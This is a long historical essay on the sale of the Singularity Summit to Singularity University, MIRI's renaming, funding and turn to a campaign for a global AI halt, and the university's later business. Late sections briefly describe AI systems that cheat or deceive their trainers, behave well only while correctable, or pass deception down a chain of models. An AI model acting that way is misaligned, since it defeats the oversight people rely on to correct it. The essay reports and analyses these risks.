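Rob Nail, the university's chief executive, expected the Summit to enrich its courses, bring it new ideas and widen its international network. The university planned to expand the conference and organise it into eight tracks based on its own subjects: AI and robotics, energy and the environment, biotechnology, medicine and neuroscience, computing and networks, nanotechnology, entrepreneurship, and design. No track was devoted to law, policy and ethics, which had been one of the university's ten fields of study in 2009.

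This would have been a smaller change than it sounds, because the university was proposing to organise the conference around what most of its speakers already talked about. Three-quarters of the talks at the last five Summits had been about neither the dangers of AI nor the benefits of technology, and biotechnology and neuroscience had been on the programme for years.

Muehlhauser gave two reasons for selling. The first was that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000, when the Institute set out to study the science and ethics of self-improving AI. This was a politer version of Yudkowsky's complaint in 2007 that people mashed three different ideas together under the word. The university had since used it to label courses about solar power and phone applications, but Muehlhauser did not claim that the university was using the word wrongly.

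His second reason was the move from movement-building to research, which the Singularity Institute had been preparing since 2011. The Institute announced the move in the December newsletter under the slogan "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The university's press release, which also quoted Muehlhauser, said that the Institute was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

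Whether the mission was accomplished well enough depends on how many supporters the Summit was still bringing in. A year later, MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across it. About 35 people replied. Twenty-one had found MIRI through Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong or his earlier posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and four through his Harry Potter story. About ten had found it some other way, so at most about 30 per cent of those who replied could have come through the Summit.

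The survey probably understates the Summit's value, because it covered only people who were still giving after the conference was sold and left out people like Chalmers, whose help was academic. But it supports the view that the Institute could find donors without a conference. MIRI also believed the Summit had cost it some donations, because some supporters bought a ticket instead of giving, or gave less after buying one. By 2014 it had no plans to sell tickets to a new conference.

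The sale also let Muehlhauser present the year as a success. In his January newsletter, he reviewed the four priorities from the August 2011 plan, the last of which was to run the Summit. He reported that the Institute had held its most professional Summit yet and then sold it.

### Choosing a neutral name

MIRI told its supporters on 30 January that it had agreed to change its name as part of the sale, so that people would stop confusing the Institute with Singularity University. The contract apparently did not specify the new name. The Institute chose "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" after what it called much discussion and market research.

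MIRI expected supporters to complain that its new name did not explain what the organisation did. According to its research, this was an advantage. Researchers had told it that they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". They also warned that an organisation's work may change, so its name should be general enough to still fit. MIRI pointed to five research centres with very general names, including the Santa Fe Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study. It also liked that "MIRI" was easy to spell and pronounce, though it had failed to get the domain miri.org.

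The researchers' preference is easy to understand. The name "Singularity Institute" associated everyone who worked there with a disputed prediction, and a young mathematician would have had to explain the name in every later job application. The work also did not depend on the prediction, as Armstrong's talk at the last Summit had shown. Someone could study how to give a machine reliable goals while doubting that machines would ever improve themselves quickly.

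Joshua Fox saw another advantage in "machine intelligence", which he thought rid the Institute of two embarrassing terms at once. He believed "artificial intelligence" had been taboo in the software industry since the early 1990s, when the field lost much of its funding and reputation. At a start-up where he had worked, nobody used the term even inside the company, although one of the founders had a master's degree in the subject. But his evidence came from business. The taboo was evidently weaker in the universities from which MIRI hoped to recruit, since two of MIRI's five examples, the laboratories at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had "artificial intelligence" in their names.

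Fox also noticed a drawback of the new name, which was general enough to suit any group doing AI research. MIRI wanted to make an intelligence explosion less likely to go badly. It did not want to speed up the development of machine intelligence, but a stranger could reasonably have assumed from the name that it did. The old full name, "Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence", had the same fault, but it had been accurate in 2000.

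### How LessWrong readers took it

Most LessWrong readers who discussed the change approved of it. Several found the old name clumsy, and one thought that "singularity" sounded pseudoscientific. Another discovered that "Miri" is also the title of a *Star Trek* episode about children who believe they are immune to the disease that has devastated their planet, and who nearly refuse to help cure it. A reply, apparently from the staff, said nobody at the Institute had known about the episode.

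One reader suspected that the Institute simply wanted to escape the bad image of its old name. Another replied that there had to be some motive besides embarrassment, quoting the announcement that the Institute had agreed with the university to change its name. The same reader was not convinced that confusion between the two organisations had been a real problem, or that whatever the university had offered was worth the change.

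Others replied that the confusion was constant. One had recently explained to someone that the university had bought the Summit from the Institute, only for that person to send an email mistaking the Institute for the buyer and trying to sell it a product. Another had stayed with a friend in the San Francisco Bay Area who claimed to know many people at the Institute but kept naming people the guest didn't know, all of whom turned out to be from the university. A third found that people in pubs who had heard the word "singularity" immediately thought of Kurzweil. Someone who had dealt with journalists wrote that almost all of them mixed up the two organisations.

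These are anecdotes from supporters, but they agree with older evidence. In 2008 a reader of Carr's blog assumed that the Summit belonged to the people planning the university. The confusion was also worse for the Institute than for the university, because a mathematician who took the Institute for a business school would probably not apply for a job there, while a company that confused the two might still book an executive course.

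The Institute signed the contract voluntarily, so the contract does not entirely rule out the suspicion. Yudkowsky had stopped using the word "singularity" years before, and the market research shows that the Institute knew what researchers thought of names like its old one. But it had moved its main website to singularity.org in June 2012, half a year after the university approached it. An organisation already trying to drop the word is unlikely to have done that, unless it hoped to raise the price. Most likely, the sale determined when the name changed, and by then few people at the Institute minded giving up the old name.

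### A friendly sale

Neither organisation mentioned a disagreement about AI risk when it announced the sale. Nail said the university was proud to support "serious research on the implications of AI", for which, he added, the Institute was well respected. The Institute told its donors that the conference was going to an organisation with "a strong commitment to maintaining its quality". The two organisations did split, but their announcements were friendly. Fox began his February 2013 history of them with the good news that there had been no "Singularity Wars". He had expected a squabble over the name but had heard only confusion.

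Politeness in a press release is weak evidence of good relations, because a buyer and a seller both have reasons to keep quiet about their differences. The promise to co-produce later Summits is somewhat better evidence, since people who have fallen out seldom plan more work together. So is a comment that Muehlhauser, the head of MIRI, left under Fox's article two weeks after the institute dropped "Singularity" from its name. Fox had written that the university's work had little to do with the singularity, even as Kurzweil defined it. Muehlhauser expected the university to reply that the singularity, in Kurzweil's sense, was technological change that kept accelerating until it transformed the world, and that the university was helping people to contribute to that change, or at least to ride the wave. Fox accepted that the word could now mean accelerating change in general.

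The disagreement remained. According to Fox, Yudkowsky called what the university did "technoyay". Muehlhauser declared the Summit to be "in good hands" in a newsletter that he also used to advertise his upcoming talk at Stanford. He planned to argue that superhuman AI would by default be bad for humanity, and that safety research should therefore outpace research on making AI more capable. The university existed partly to help people develop such technologies, but nobody pointed out the conflict, and the sale did not depend on resolving it.

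Fox and one of his readers explained the outcome with an idea from the economist Ronald Coase. If two parties can bargain easily over something, it will end up with whichever of them values it more, no matter who owned it first. If, for example, the conference and the name were worth $200,000 to the Institute and $600,000 to the university, any price in between would leave both better off, and they could agree on one without agreeing about AI. Their different ideas helped to create the gap in value, because the university could find customers in a large audience interested in new technology, while the Institute now wanted a handful of mathematicians.

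The Summit had also been useful to people outside the two organisations, such as the academics who had encountered the argument about AI risk there. They had no part in negotiating the sale, and its published terms did not require Singularity University to keep the dangers of AI on the programme.

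## Singularity University as a business since 2012

Singularity University was turning itself into a company in the year it negotiated for the Summit. In July 2012 a spokesman told *Wired* that the school was considering becoming a for-profit but had not decided. State records already showed a corporation called Singularity Education Group, according to Higher Ed Dive's summary of the *Wired* report. In 2013 that corporation took over the university's trade name.

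### What the new legal form allowed

The benefit corporation, which California introduced at the start of 2012, is a compromise between a nonprofit and an ordinary company. A nonprofit can't issue shares or pay its surplus to its founders. An ordinary company can do both, but its directors may face complaints if they put a cause ahead of shareholders' returns. A benefit corporation pays tax, sells shares and can pay dividends, but it commits itself to having a positive effect on society and the environment. Its directors must consider workers, customers and the community as well as shareholders, and it must report every year on how well it has done, using a standard set by an outside body.

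This commitment is hard to enforce because students and the public generally cannot sue a benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, although shareholders and directors can. A company gets the legal status by putting the required wording in its articles, and no official checks its good works. Singularity University describes itself as a "certified" benefit corporation, which may give the impression of such a check, but certification is a separate scheme run by a private nonprofit called B Lab.

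For the founders, the main attraction of becoming a business was probably access to capital. In 2011 the university took in $176,000 more than it spent. At that rate it would have needed about 180 years to save the $32 million it raised from investors in a single round in 2018. The main drawback was that donors could no longer deduct their gifts from their taxes, and gifts had made up a third of the university's revenue in 2011. But many of its backers were companies, which could still deduct sponsorships as business expenses.

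Kurzweil, then the university's chancellor, took a job at Google in December 2012, days after the university announced that it had bought the Summit. Google had been the university's first corporate sponsor. Kurzweil became a director of engineering there and worked on machine learning and language understanding, helping to build the human-level AI he had been forecasting for years.

### Three per cent of the students' companies

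The university's first new line of business was an incubator, SU Labs. Greenwald (2013) wrote in the *Fortune* article *A different kind of incubator* that a typical start-up programme took up to 6 per cent of a young company in return for roughly $10,000, plus a bonus for each founder, and three months of help. SU Labs took 3 per cent and gave no cash, but provided office space, mentoring and permanent access to the university's alumni. Most of its companies came out of the student projects meant to help a billion people.

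Gabriel Baldinucci, who ran SU Labs, said it would turn away a company that promised a good return but did nothing for "humanity's grand challenges". He wanted ten large corporations to work alongside the start-ups that year, and planned to use their money for an investment fund. Coca-Cola was in talks, and Unicef had joined free of charge. *Fortune* first reported that Coca-Cola had signed up, then printed a correction.

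An incubator of this kind earns money slowly. A company must be worth $50 million before a 3 per cent stake in it is worth $1.5 million, the amount Google eventually gave the university each year. Even then, the university can't spend the money until it sells the shares. Outside investors provided money sooner. WestRiver Group, an investment firm, has been the lead investor since 2016, according to *Aaron Vaccaro*, Singularity's profile of its president. Boeing helped to lead the $32 million funding round in February 2018.

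### Google's grant and the *Bloomberg Businessweek* investigation

On 15 February 2018, within days of the news about the investment, *Bloomberg Businessweek* published an investigation of the university by Sarah McBride. It reported allegations that a teacher had sexually harassed a student (Bloomberg later wrote of sexual assault), that an executive had played a part in a theft, and that the university had engaged in discrimination. Faculty members complained that the company cared too much about profit. The article also reported that Google had ended its grant of $1.5 million a year.

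The chief executive replied two days later in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (Nail, 2018). He wrote that many of the accusations concerned a "predecessor organization" and people who had since left. He said the company did not tolerate discrimination or impropriety, and that outside audits had repeatedly found its employment practices in order.

The nonprofit and the company were legally different, but the company kept the nonprofit's name, its courses and its chief executive, Nail. His point about the people involved is better, because it is fair to distinguish the company's present staff from those who have left. The conversion doesn't answer the complaint about profit, since that complaint was about the company.

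On Google, Nail mainly disputed the order of events. He said the university had decided to postpone and redesign its summer course for graduates, by then called the Global Solutions Program, months before Google made its decision. As a result, he said, Google had "reduced" its funding for the course but continued to support another of the university's projects for start-ups. He said fourteen staff had lost their jobs because the course had stopped, not because of Google's funding decision.

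If Nail was right, the university chose to give up the summer course, and it had a financial reason to do so. The course had lost money in 2011 while the executive courses made a large surplus, and investors who had just put in $32 million would want more executive courses. But the summer course was also where students worked on poverty, disease and energy, which Page had asked for in 2008 as a condition of Google's support. Nail promised to relaunch the course, but in 2026 the company lists no graduate summer course among its programmes.

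### New owners of old names

The university spent part of its new money on other businesses. In March 2019 it bought Uncommon Partners, a consulting firm that one of its teachers had co-founded the year before (High, 2019, *Singularity University Acquires Uncommon Partners To Build Innovation Lab*). It also bought the news website Futurism and licensed partners in Brazil and Australia to run its programmes there. That year it moved its headquarters from the NASA site to Santa Clara, a few miles away.

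In November 2019 Nail left after eight years in charge. The executive chairman, Erik Anderson, told the faculty by email that the company would also cut staff. Bloomberg, which had seen the email, called the changes part of an "extended decline" (quoted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*).

Anderson, who had founded the lead investor, WestRiver, became chief executive on 1 January 2023, according to Singularity University. Aaron Vaccaro, who became president the same year, had been a vice-president at WestRiver and is still one of its operating partners. The company therefore passed from its founders' circle to its investors without anyone announcing a sale. Its website still lists Diamandis and Kurzweil as the founders.

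The company has used several names, though its business has changed less often. In June 2021 it created a new corporate structure called Singularity Group, and Singularity University (2021) announced that it would "impact a billion people over the next five years". It sold Futurism less than two months later. By August 2025 it was using the name Singularity University in press releases again, although it has never been accredited as a university. On its website it mostly calls itself Singularity.

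The five years ended in June 2026. The closest thing to a public count is the company's 2025 statement that it had "inspired over 200,000 leaders" since 2008, which is 0.02% of a billion. Nobody could check whether each leader affects thousands of others, as the company might answer, and if the target counts indirect effects that loosely, no result could show that the company missed it.

### The outbreak at Abundance360

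Diamandis started Abundance360, an invitation-only programme for entrepreneurs and executives, in 2013. It later became one of the university's programmes. In January 2021 he held its yearly meeting indoors in Culver City, when the Los Angeles area had banned gatherings because of Covid-19 and Southern California's intensive-care units were full. The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2021) reprints Eileen Guo's *MIT Technology Review* investigation of the event.

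At least 86 staff, speakers and guests took part, and some guests had paid $35,000. The organisers tested everyone daily and did not require masks. At least 32 people later tested positive, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Attendees of COVID-19 superspreader conference in California offered fake infection treatments afterward*. That is more than a third of those known to have been there.

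Diamandis, who also caught the virus, had expected the tests to create an "immunity bubble". AP (2021) quoted him admitting "I was wrong" and concluding that negative results can make people less careful. A test can miss an infection in its first days, so testing works best alongside masks and distancing, but he had used it in place of both. Jamais Cascio had complained in 2010 that the university's courses left out failures, and this was a clear example of one.

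The company's guests were then invited to a webinar about treatment. According to *MIT Technology Review*, a physician at the webinar recommended treatments that the magazine called fraudulent and a Stanford professor of law and medicine called "quackery". Diamandis used the webinar to promote one of his own companies, as The Daily Beast reported in *Biotech Executive Apologizes for Superspreader Conference by Promoting His Unapproved Products*.

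### What the company sells now

In 2026 Singularity describes itself in *Education for exponential times* as "executive education for leaders who need to see what is coming". It offers a five-day course for executives, custom courses for individual companies, and a three-day course on biotechnology. The main course takes place in a hotel in Mountain View, near the NASA site where the university began.

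| Executive course | Length | Fee | Fee per day | Participants | Income if all pay in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in 2013 | 7 days | up to $12,000 | up to about $1,710 | about 80 | about $960,000 |
| May 2027 | 5 days | $15,900 | $3,180 | up to 120 | about $1.9 million |

Prices in general rose by roughly 40 per cent over those years, so the daily fee has gone up by about 30 per cent in real terms. More than 15,000 people have taken the course, and executives have remained willing to pay for it.

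### The Summit becomes a franchise

Singularity University had promised to produce some later Summits with the Institute, but none seems to have had the backing of both organisations. In the second half of the decade, the university held its own yearly Global Summit in San Francisco.

The Summit name has lasted longest abroad. Singularity allows approved partners to run Summits and short leadership courses in their own country or city. In his February 2018 reply to *Bloomberg Businessweek*, Nail mentioned that the staff and a local organiser were preparing for a Summit in Sydney. A Singularity Summit took place in Madrid in November 2024, and partners held others in South Africa, Brazil and India in 2024 and 2025. At least 120 engineering, business and computing students attended the Indian Summit, which focused on AI, robotics and biotechnology.

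A franchise suits a company that is short of money, because local organisers do most of the work and normally carry most of the risk. Nobody in California has to assemble a programme like those of 2006 to 2012, which included critics such as McKibben and Hughes. The Institute had sold a conference with particular speakers and a particular quarrel, but only the title proved useful to the buyer.

### Kurzweil on the dangers of AI

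Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Nearer* in June 2024, keeping his earlier dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. Most AI researchers had found the 2029 date eccentric in 2005, but by 2024 many thought it reasonable or even late.

The book's chapter on peril is closer to the Institute's view of AI than his earlier writing was. He describes three kinds of danger. People may misuse AI, programmers may give it a goal that differs from what they want (outer misalignment), or the system may learn harmful ways of reaching its goal (inner misalignment). He regards superintelligence as the greatest peril because it might get around any precaution.

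He had believed this last point in 2005, when he concluded that no purely technical strategy could work, but in 2024 he described several with approval. In one, two AIs argue about a question in front of a human judge, and each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. In another, people use a weak AI they trust to help them train a stronger one, then use that one to help train an even stronger one, and so on. He thought the problem would be very hard but that people would have AI's help in solving it.

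The debate works only if a false argument is harder to defend than a true one, even when the judge understands much less than the debaters. The chain of AIs works only if every system in it is sound, since one that has learned to deceive its trainers could pass that fault on to the next. Still, researchers can test such proposals on present systems, which was never possible with Kurzweil's earlier assurance that machines would pick up the values of a decent society.

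Kurzweil didn't accept that the danger was a reason to slow down. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and Tallinn had helped to found, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Kurzweil declined to sign it, objecting that the criterion was too vague, that those who paused would fall behind those who didn't, and that medicine and other fields would lose the benefits. He had made much the same argument against bans at the 2009 Summit. He still expected people to connect their brains to computers in the 2030s, and described himself as cautiously optimistic.

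### Optimism as a decision

Diamandis has invited people who fear AI to speak. At his Abundance Summit in March 2024, Elon Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 or 20 per cent, but said a good outcome was still more likely. Diamandis also had Kurzweil debate the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google the year before to speak freely about the danger.

Diamandis's own messages are about opportunity. His *What you missed from the Abundance Summit* (2025) quoted Kurzweil's forecast that humanity would make a century's worth of progress between 2025 and 2035. This follows from the doubling that Kurzweil has always assumed. If progress doubles every decade, each decade brings about as much as the previous ten combined. The same rule would have given the same answer in 1925 or 1975, so the forecast contains no information about AI in particular or about whether the progress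 will be good for people.

Singularity's *The Abundance Summit made one thing clear*, written by an employee of the company, describes the 2026 meeting. Diamandis told his guests that he was "so excited" about superintelligence, robotics and longer lives arriving together, and urged them to act from confidence instead of fear. He also quoted the biologist E. O. Wilson's remark that humanity has Stone Age emotions, medieval institutions and godlike technology. The employee concluded from this that the main challenge would be "the quality of our choices", which is true only if people stay in control of the technology.

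The same article refers to an "intelligence explosion in software" and illustrates it with AI benchmark results that double every six or seven months. Steady doubling belongs to Kurzweil's school, not Good's, and Yudkowsky had complained about this sort of mixture in 2007.

The company's other publications pay some attention to AI safety. Its resources page lists 36 items from 2024 to July 2026, and judging by their titles, one is about alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want. *A New Moral Compass for AI* presents a system developed by a team under Nell Watson, Singularity University's fellow for ethics. Before an AI agent acts, the system checks its plans against rules the user has chosen. This allows for differences in people's values, a problem that the Institute's early work on Friendly AI also had to face. The system would be less useful against an agent clever enough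 to mislead it.

In Singularity University's *Nell Watson on How AI Is Already Rewiring Us*, an August 2025 interview, Watson argued that the real danger of AI "isn't Terminator". The Institute's staff would have agreed, since they never thought a machine had to hate people to be dangerous. Singularity had also covered the subject in early 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, when it published a podcast called "The Existential Threat of AI Alignment" and an article on alignment within two weeks of each other.

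In a February 2026 newsletter on the road to human-level AI, Singularity reported that the researchers Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun doubted whether language models would get there. Sutskever expected it to take 5 to 20 years. Singularity described the AI that Sutskever's company hoped to build, but did not mention why he had named the company Safe Superintelligence. It also noted that engineers at Anthropic were using AI to write a notable fraction of their code, and called this "a very old story in technology", in which each generation of tools helps to make the next. By September, according to Anthropic's securities filing, the fraction was over 90 per cent. Kurzweil based his law of accelerating returns on this process, which in Good's version changes once the tools can do the designers' work.

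Executives hear little about such a change. Of the 25 sample sessions Singularity lists for its five-day course, none has a title or description about AI catastrophe or losing control of AI. Nail, who now teaches there, has a session on jobs subtitled "How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love A.I." The session closest to the Institute's subject is a workshop on the third day, taught by Alix Rübsaam, a philosopher who works on bias in algorithms. Participants build an AI and then look for the gap between what they intended and what they made. The workshop is a good introduction to the problem, but the Institute was worried about machines that would prevent people from correcting such a gap, whereas a company that finds one in a hiring program can correct it the following week.

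Diamandis offered $5.5 million in prizes to film-makers and inventors with hopeful visions of the future, for an event in Los Angeles on 25 September 2026. The organisers considered the usual stories of ruined cities a failure of imagination, and Moonshots' *An invitation from befores & afters* describes optimism as "a decision, not a feeling". Jed McCaleb, the programmer whose gift of cryptocurrency helped pay for MIRI's research in 2013, was one of the founding patrons.

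## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013

In April 2013, four months after the sale of the Summit, MIRI (2013) told its supporters that it would now concentrate on research, above all on mathematics. It had previously also run the conference, which now belonged to Singularity University, and the rationality training, which now belonged to CFAR. Ten years later, MIRI went back to addressing the public. By then it wanted governments to stop the development of advanced AI everywhere, which was closer to what Bill McKibben had wanted in 2006 than to anything the Institute had proposed at its own conference.

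### Mathematics for a machine that trusts itself

The turn to mathematics began with the workshop of November 2012. The four participants were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Google employees Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász (MIRI, 2013). They studied how a reasoner can have beliefs about its own beliefs. In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski had proved that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is false".

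The four replaced true and false with probabilities. A sentence can still state that its own probability is below 1, and a system with exact information about all its probabilities would contradict itself over that sentence. They showed that the contradiction disappears if the system's information about its probabilities can be arbitrarily precise but never exact.

MIRI cared about this because a machine that redesigns itself has to judge whether its successor will reason soundly. Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's, implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so it can't prove that a successor that reasons the same way is sound. MIRI's researchers also worked on how a machine should make decisions, and on how to build one that lets its makers correct it.

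MIRI preferred mathematics to philosophy and forecasting because few people could do useful work on AI strategy, and those who tried first had to accept several disputed assumptions. A mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without believing that AI was dangerous. Well-known scientists had appeared at the Summits without engaging with the Institute's research, but Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, read and commented on a draft of one result within hours of MIRI's posting it.

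Mathematical research was also cheap, and MIRI expected a workshop for four to eight people to cost about $5,000, the price of one place on a three-day course at Singularity University. In its review of 2013, MIRI estimated that it had published roughly as much Friendly AI research that year as in all previous years combined. This was a good result for one year, but it also shows how little the Institute had published in its first twelve years.

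MIRI reported in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) that newcomers found it hard to contribute at workshops and needed tutorials first. It also planned to publish Yudkowsky's Sequences as a book, because the people who had contributed most to the research had read them. The years of movement-building had therefore supplied researchers as well as donors. MIRI also considered corporate sponsors but doubted it would find any, since its work had little near-term commercial use.

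### The conferences that took over

MIRI said it cut its public outreach because it was unsure that more publicity would achieve much, and because it could not match the prestige of two university centres that had taken up the subject, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. By June 2014 it was leaving most outreach to them, to Tegmark's Future of Life Institute and to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. According to Timelines, the 2009 edition of the standard AI textbook, which Russell wrote with Norvig, was the first edition to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky.

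In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference called "The Future of AI" in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The guests included staff from MIRI and the two university centres, Russell, the presidents of two of the main professional bodies in AI, and researchers from Google DeepMind. Many of them signed an open letter on keeping AI beneficial. The accompanying list of research priorities drew heavily on MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added $1.2 million to Musk's $10 million for such research.

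The Summits had also brought AI researchers together with people who feared AI, but in front of a paying audience and between talks on other subjects. The San Juan conference was about AI, and its guests were easier to persuade than they would have been in 2006, because AI had begun to work. The conference could produce an agreed statement, which no Summit had tried to do, but it was open only to invited guests.

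EA Global, an effective altruism conference, took over more of the Summit's social role as a place for donors, students and researchers to meet. Amy Willey Labenz, the Summit's former producer, organised it in some years. Its programme covered AI risk alongside subjects such as global poverty. Thiel was also involved early on. *Thiel on AI and Racing with China*, a post on LessWrong, lists him as a speaker at EA Global's predecessor, the first Effective Altruism Summit, in 2013.

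### Donors who came for the danger

Thiel's support ended in 2015. The table shows the total contributions up to 30 April 2026 of some of MIRI's main named donors, as listed in MIRI's *Top Contributors*. Totals for active donors include matching funds that their gifts attracted.

| Donor | Total |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 |
| Vitalik Buterin, inventor of Ethereum | $5,411,216 |
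| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3,372,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 |
| Jed McCaleb | $773,137 |

Thiel's and Tallinn's donations to MIRI differ by less than $5,000, though Tallinn has also been the main source of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money. Thiel gave MIRI less over about ten years than he had put into DeepMind in a single investment.

Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, made its first grant to MIRI in 2016. It was run by Karnofsky, who had advised donors in 2012 not to give to the Institute. Its reviewers were still unimpressed, comparing the papers they had read to the work of an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor, and the grant was a modest $500,000. The next year Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside expert had praised a MIRI paper on assigning probabilities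 to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Karnofsky had wanted the Institute to produce work that outsiders could judge, and its mathematics met that request. Open Philanthropy gave another $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. By July 2022 the total had passed $14.7 million, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

Open Philanthropy, MIRI's new patron, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Thiel, MIRI's old patron, also made part of his fortune from Facebook, as its first outside investor.

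Cryptocurrency was the other new source of money. *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous Ethereum investor, who gave in 2018 and 2021, first among MIRI's largest contributors. The list seems to be in order of size, which would mean this investor has given more than Open Philanthropy. Gifts in 2020 and 2021 were so large that MIRI did not hold another fundraiser until December 2025. By then it was spending about $7.1 million a year, according to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), ten times as much as in 2013.

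MIRI sought $6 million in its December appeal and raised $3.4 million, with $1.8 million from about 350 donors and the rest from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Early in 2026 it received two larger gifts, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Moskovitz, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI said it had roughly tripled its reserves, enough for more than three years at its planned budget of $8 million. Reinhart had warned in 2011 that the Institute depended too heavily on a few people, and it still does, since Moskovitz alone gave more than five times as much as the 350 donors together.

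Unlike Thiel, these donors mostly came to MIRI because they feared AI. But some of the old mixture of motives remains. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in the first funding round, in 2021, of Anthropic, which builds the kind of AI that MIRI wants to halt.

### From a proof to a ban

MIRI (2025) told donors that its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 was technical research. That fairly describes the decade after 2013 but leaves out the Summit years, when the Institute spent much of its effort on building a movement. The research did not achieve its purpose, which was to understand machine reasoning well enough to design a safe mind from the start. Meanwhile, AI companies succeeded with neural networks, which nobody designs in that sense, and advanced much faster than the theory did.

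On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing a "Death with Dignity" strategy. The argument was serious despite the date. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and should aim to die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so doubling the odds adds the same amount of dignity whether they start at one in ten or one in a thousand. By this measure, even people who expect to fail have a reason to keep working.

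The public campaign began early in 2023 with an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME*. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and wrote that states should be prepared to bomb a data centre that violated it. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. In November MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, submitted his *Written statement* (2023) to a US Senate forum on AI, still describing MIRI as an organisation that studied the technical problems of making AI safe. Within weeks MIRI announced that policy and communications now came first. The *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* gave the objective as "Shut it Down", meaning that the major powers should end the development of the most capable ("frontier") AI worldwide.

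MIRI's case has changed since 2009, when Salamon's argument was weakest on why engineers would choose a dangerous goal. MIRI now argues that engineers do not choose an AI's goals. They adjust a neural network until it behaves well in training, without knowing what goals, if any, produce the behaviour. A system that behaves well while people can still correct it may behave differently once they cannot. In *The Problem*, a statement of its position, MIRI predicted an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone built smarter-than-human AI this decade. It said it was unwilling to rule out such an AI within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still twenty years away.

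The premise about training is sound. Companies find that their models cheat or deceive in ways nobody intended, and they can't yet read a model's goals from its inner workings. Near-certain extinction is harder to infer from this. Present models mostly behave as their makers trained them to, and each generation gives researchers a chance to find faults before the next. MIRI's confidence depends on what researchers learn failing to carry over to much more capable systems. Nobody can test that in advance, which is a strong reason for caution but also a reason to doubt anyone who is sure of the answer.

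Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the argument at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. It became a *New York Times* bestseller, and by June 2026 it had been translated into seven languages.

MIRI's technical governance team compared four ways governments might respond to AI that is about to surpass humans. It concluded that only a global halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, and drafted a sample treaty to show that a halt was possible. In the Washington political newspaper *The Hill*, MIRI urged the United States to lead the negotiations. On 30 April Senator Bernie Sanders held an online forum on the same theme and compared the task to controlling nuclear weapons.

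MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, which publishes news and commentary seven days a week on subjects such as jobs, robots and privacy. MIRI hopes that readers who come for these subjects will become more willing to listen to its views on extinction. The Summit also attracted people with general subjects, but its audience heard a dozen views of the danger, while AI StopWatch's readers get one because MIRI's own staff write the commentary.

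The campaign has not produced a treaty, but others have moved closer to its position. In June Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had joined the 2011 phone call on which Karnofsky and Tallinn began their discussion of the Institute. By November MIRI had noted on its updates page that the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown. It wrote there that the danger had only recently become known in the policy world, after more than two decades of warnings.

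### Thiel's second thoughts

Thiel gave his account of the Institute at the Oxford Union in January 2023. The blog post *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) includes a transcript. He remembered the Institute as "accelerationist", with some concern for safety. By 2015, he said, its people no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast as before, and it had become "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp". He thought it had gone from transhumanism to something Luddite, and he read out part of the "Death with Dignity" post as confirmation.

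Thiel's dates do not fit the record. Yudkowsky had given up on acceleration by about 2003, more than two years before the first appeal in which Thiel matched donations. Thiel helped to moderate the 2006 Summit, where Bostrom warned about superintelligence. In 2015 MIRI was doing mathematics, and it did not campaign for a halt until 2023. Thiel is right, however, that a goal he had paid for disappeared. In 2006 the Institute hoped to build a Friendly AI itself, but in 2023 it wanted nobody to build a superintelligence.

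He went much further in private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, which the *Washington Post* reported from recordings. He said the Antichrist of the twenty-first century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg. In the second lecture, according to Reason (2025), he added Bostrom and called all three "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argued for world government. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both spoken at the first Summit.

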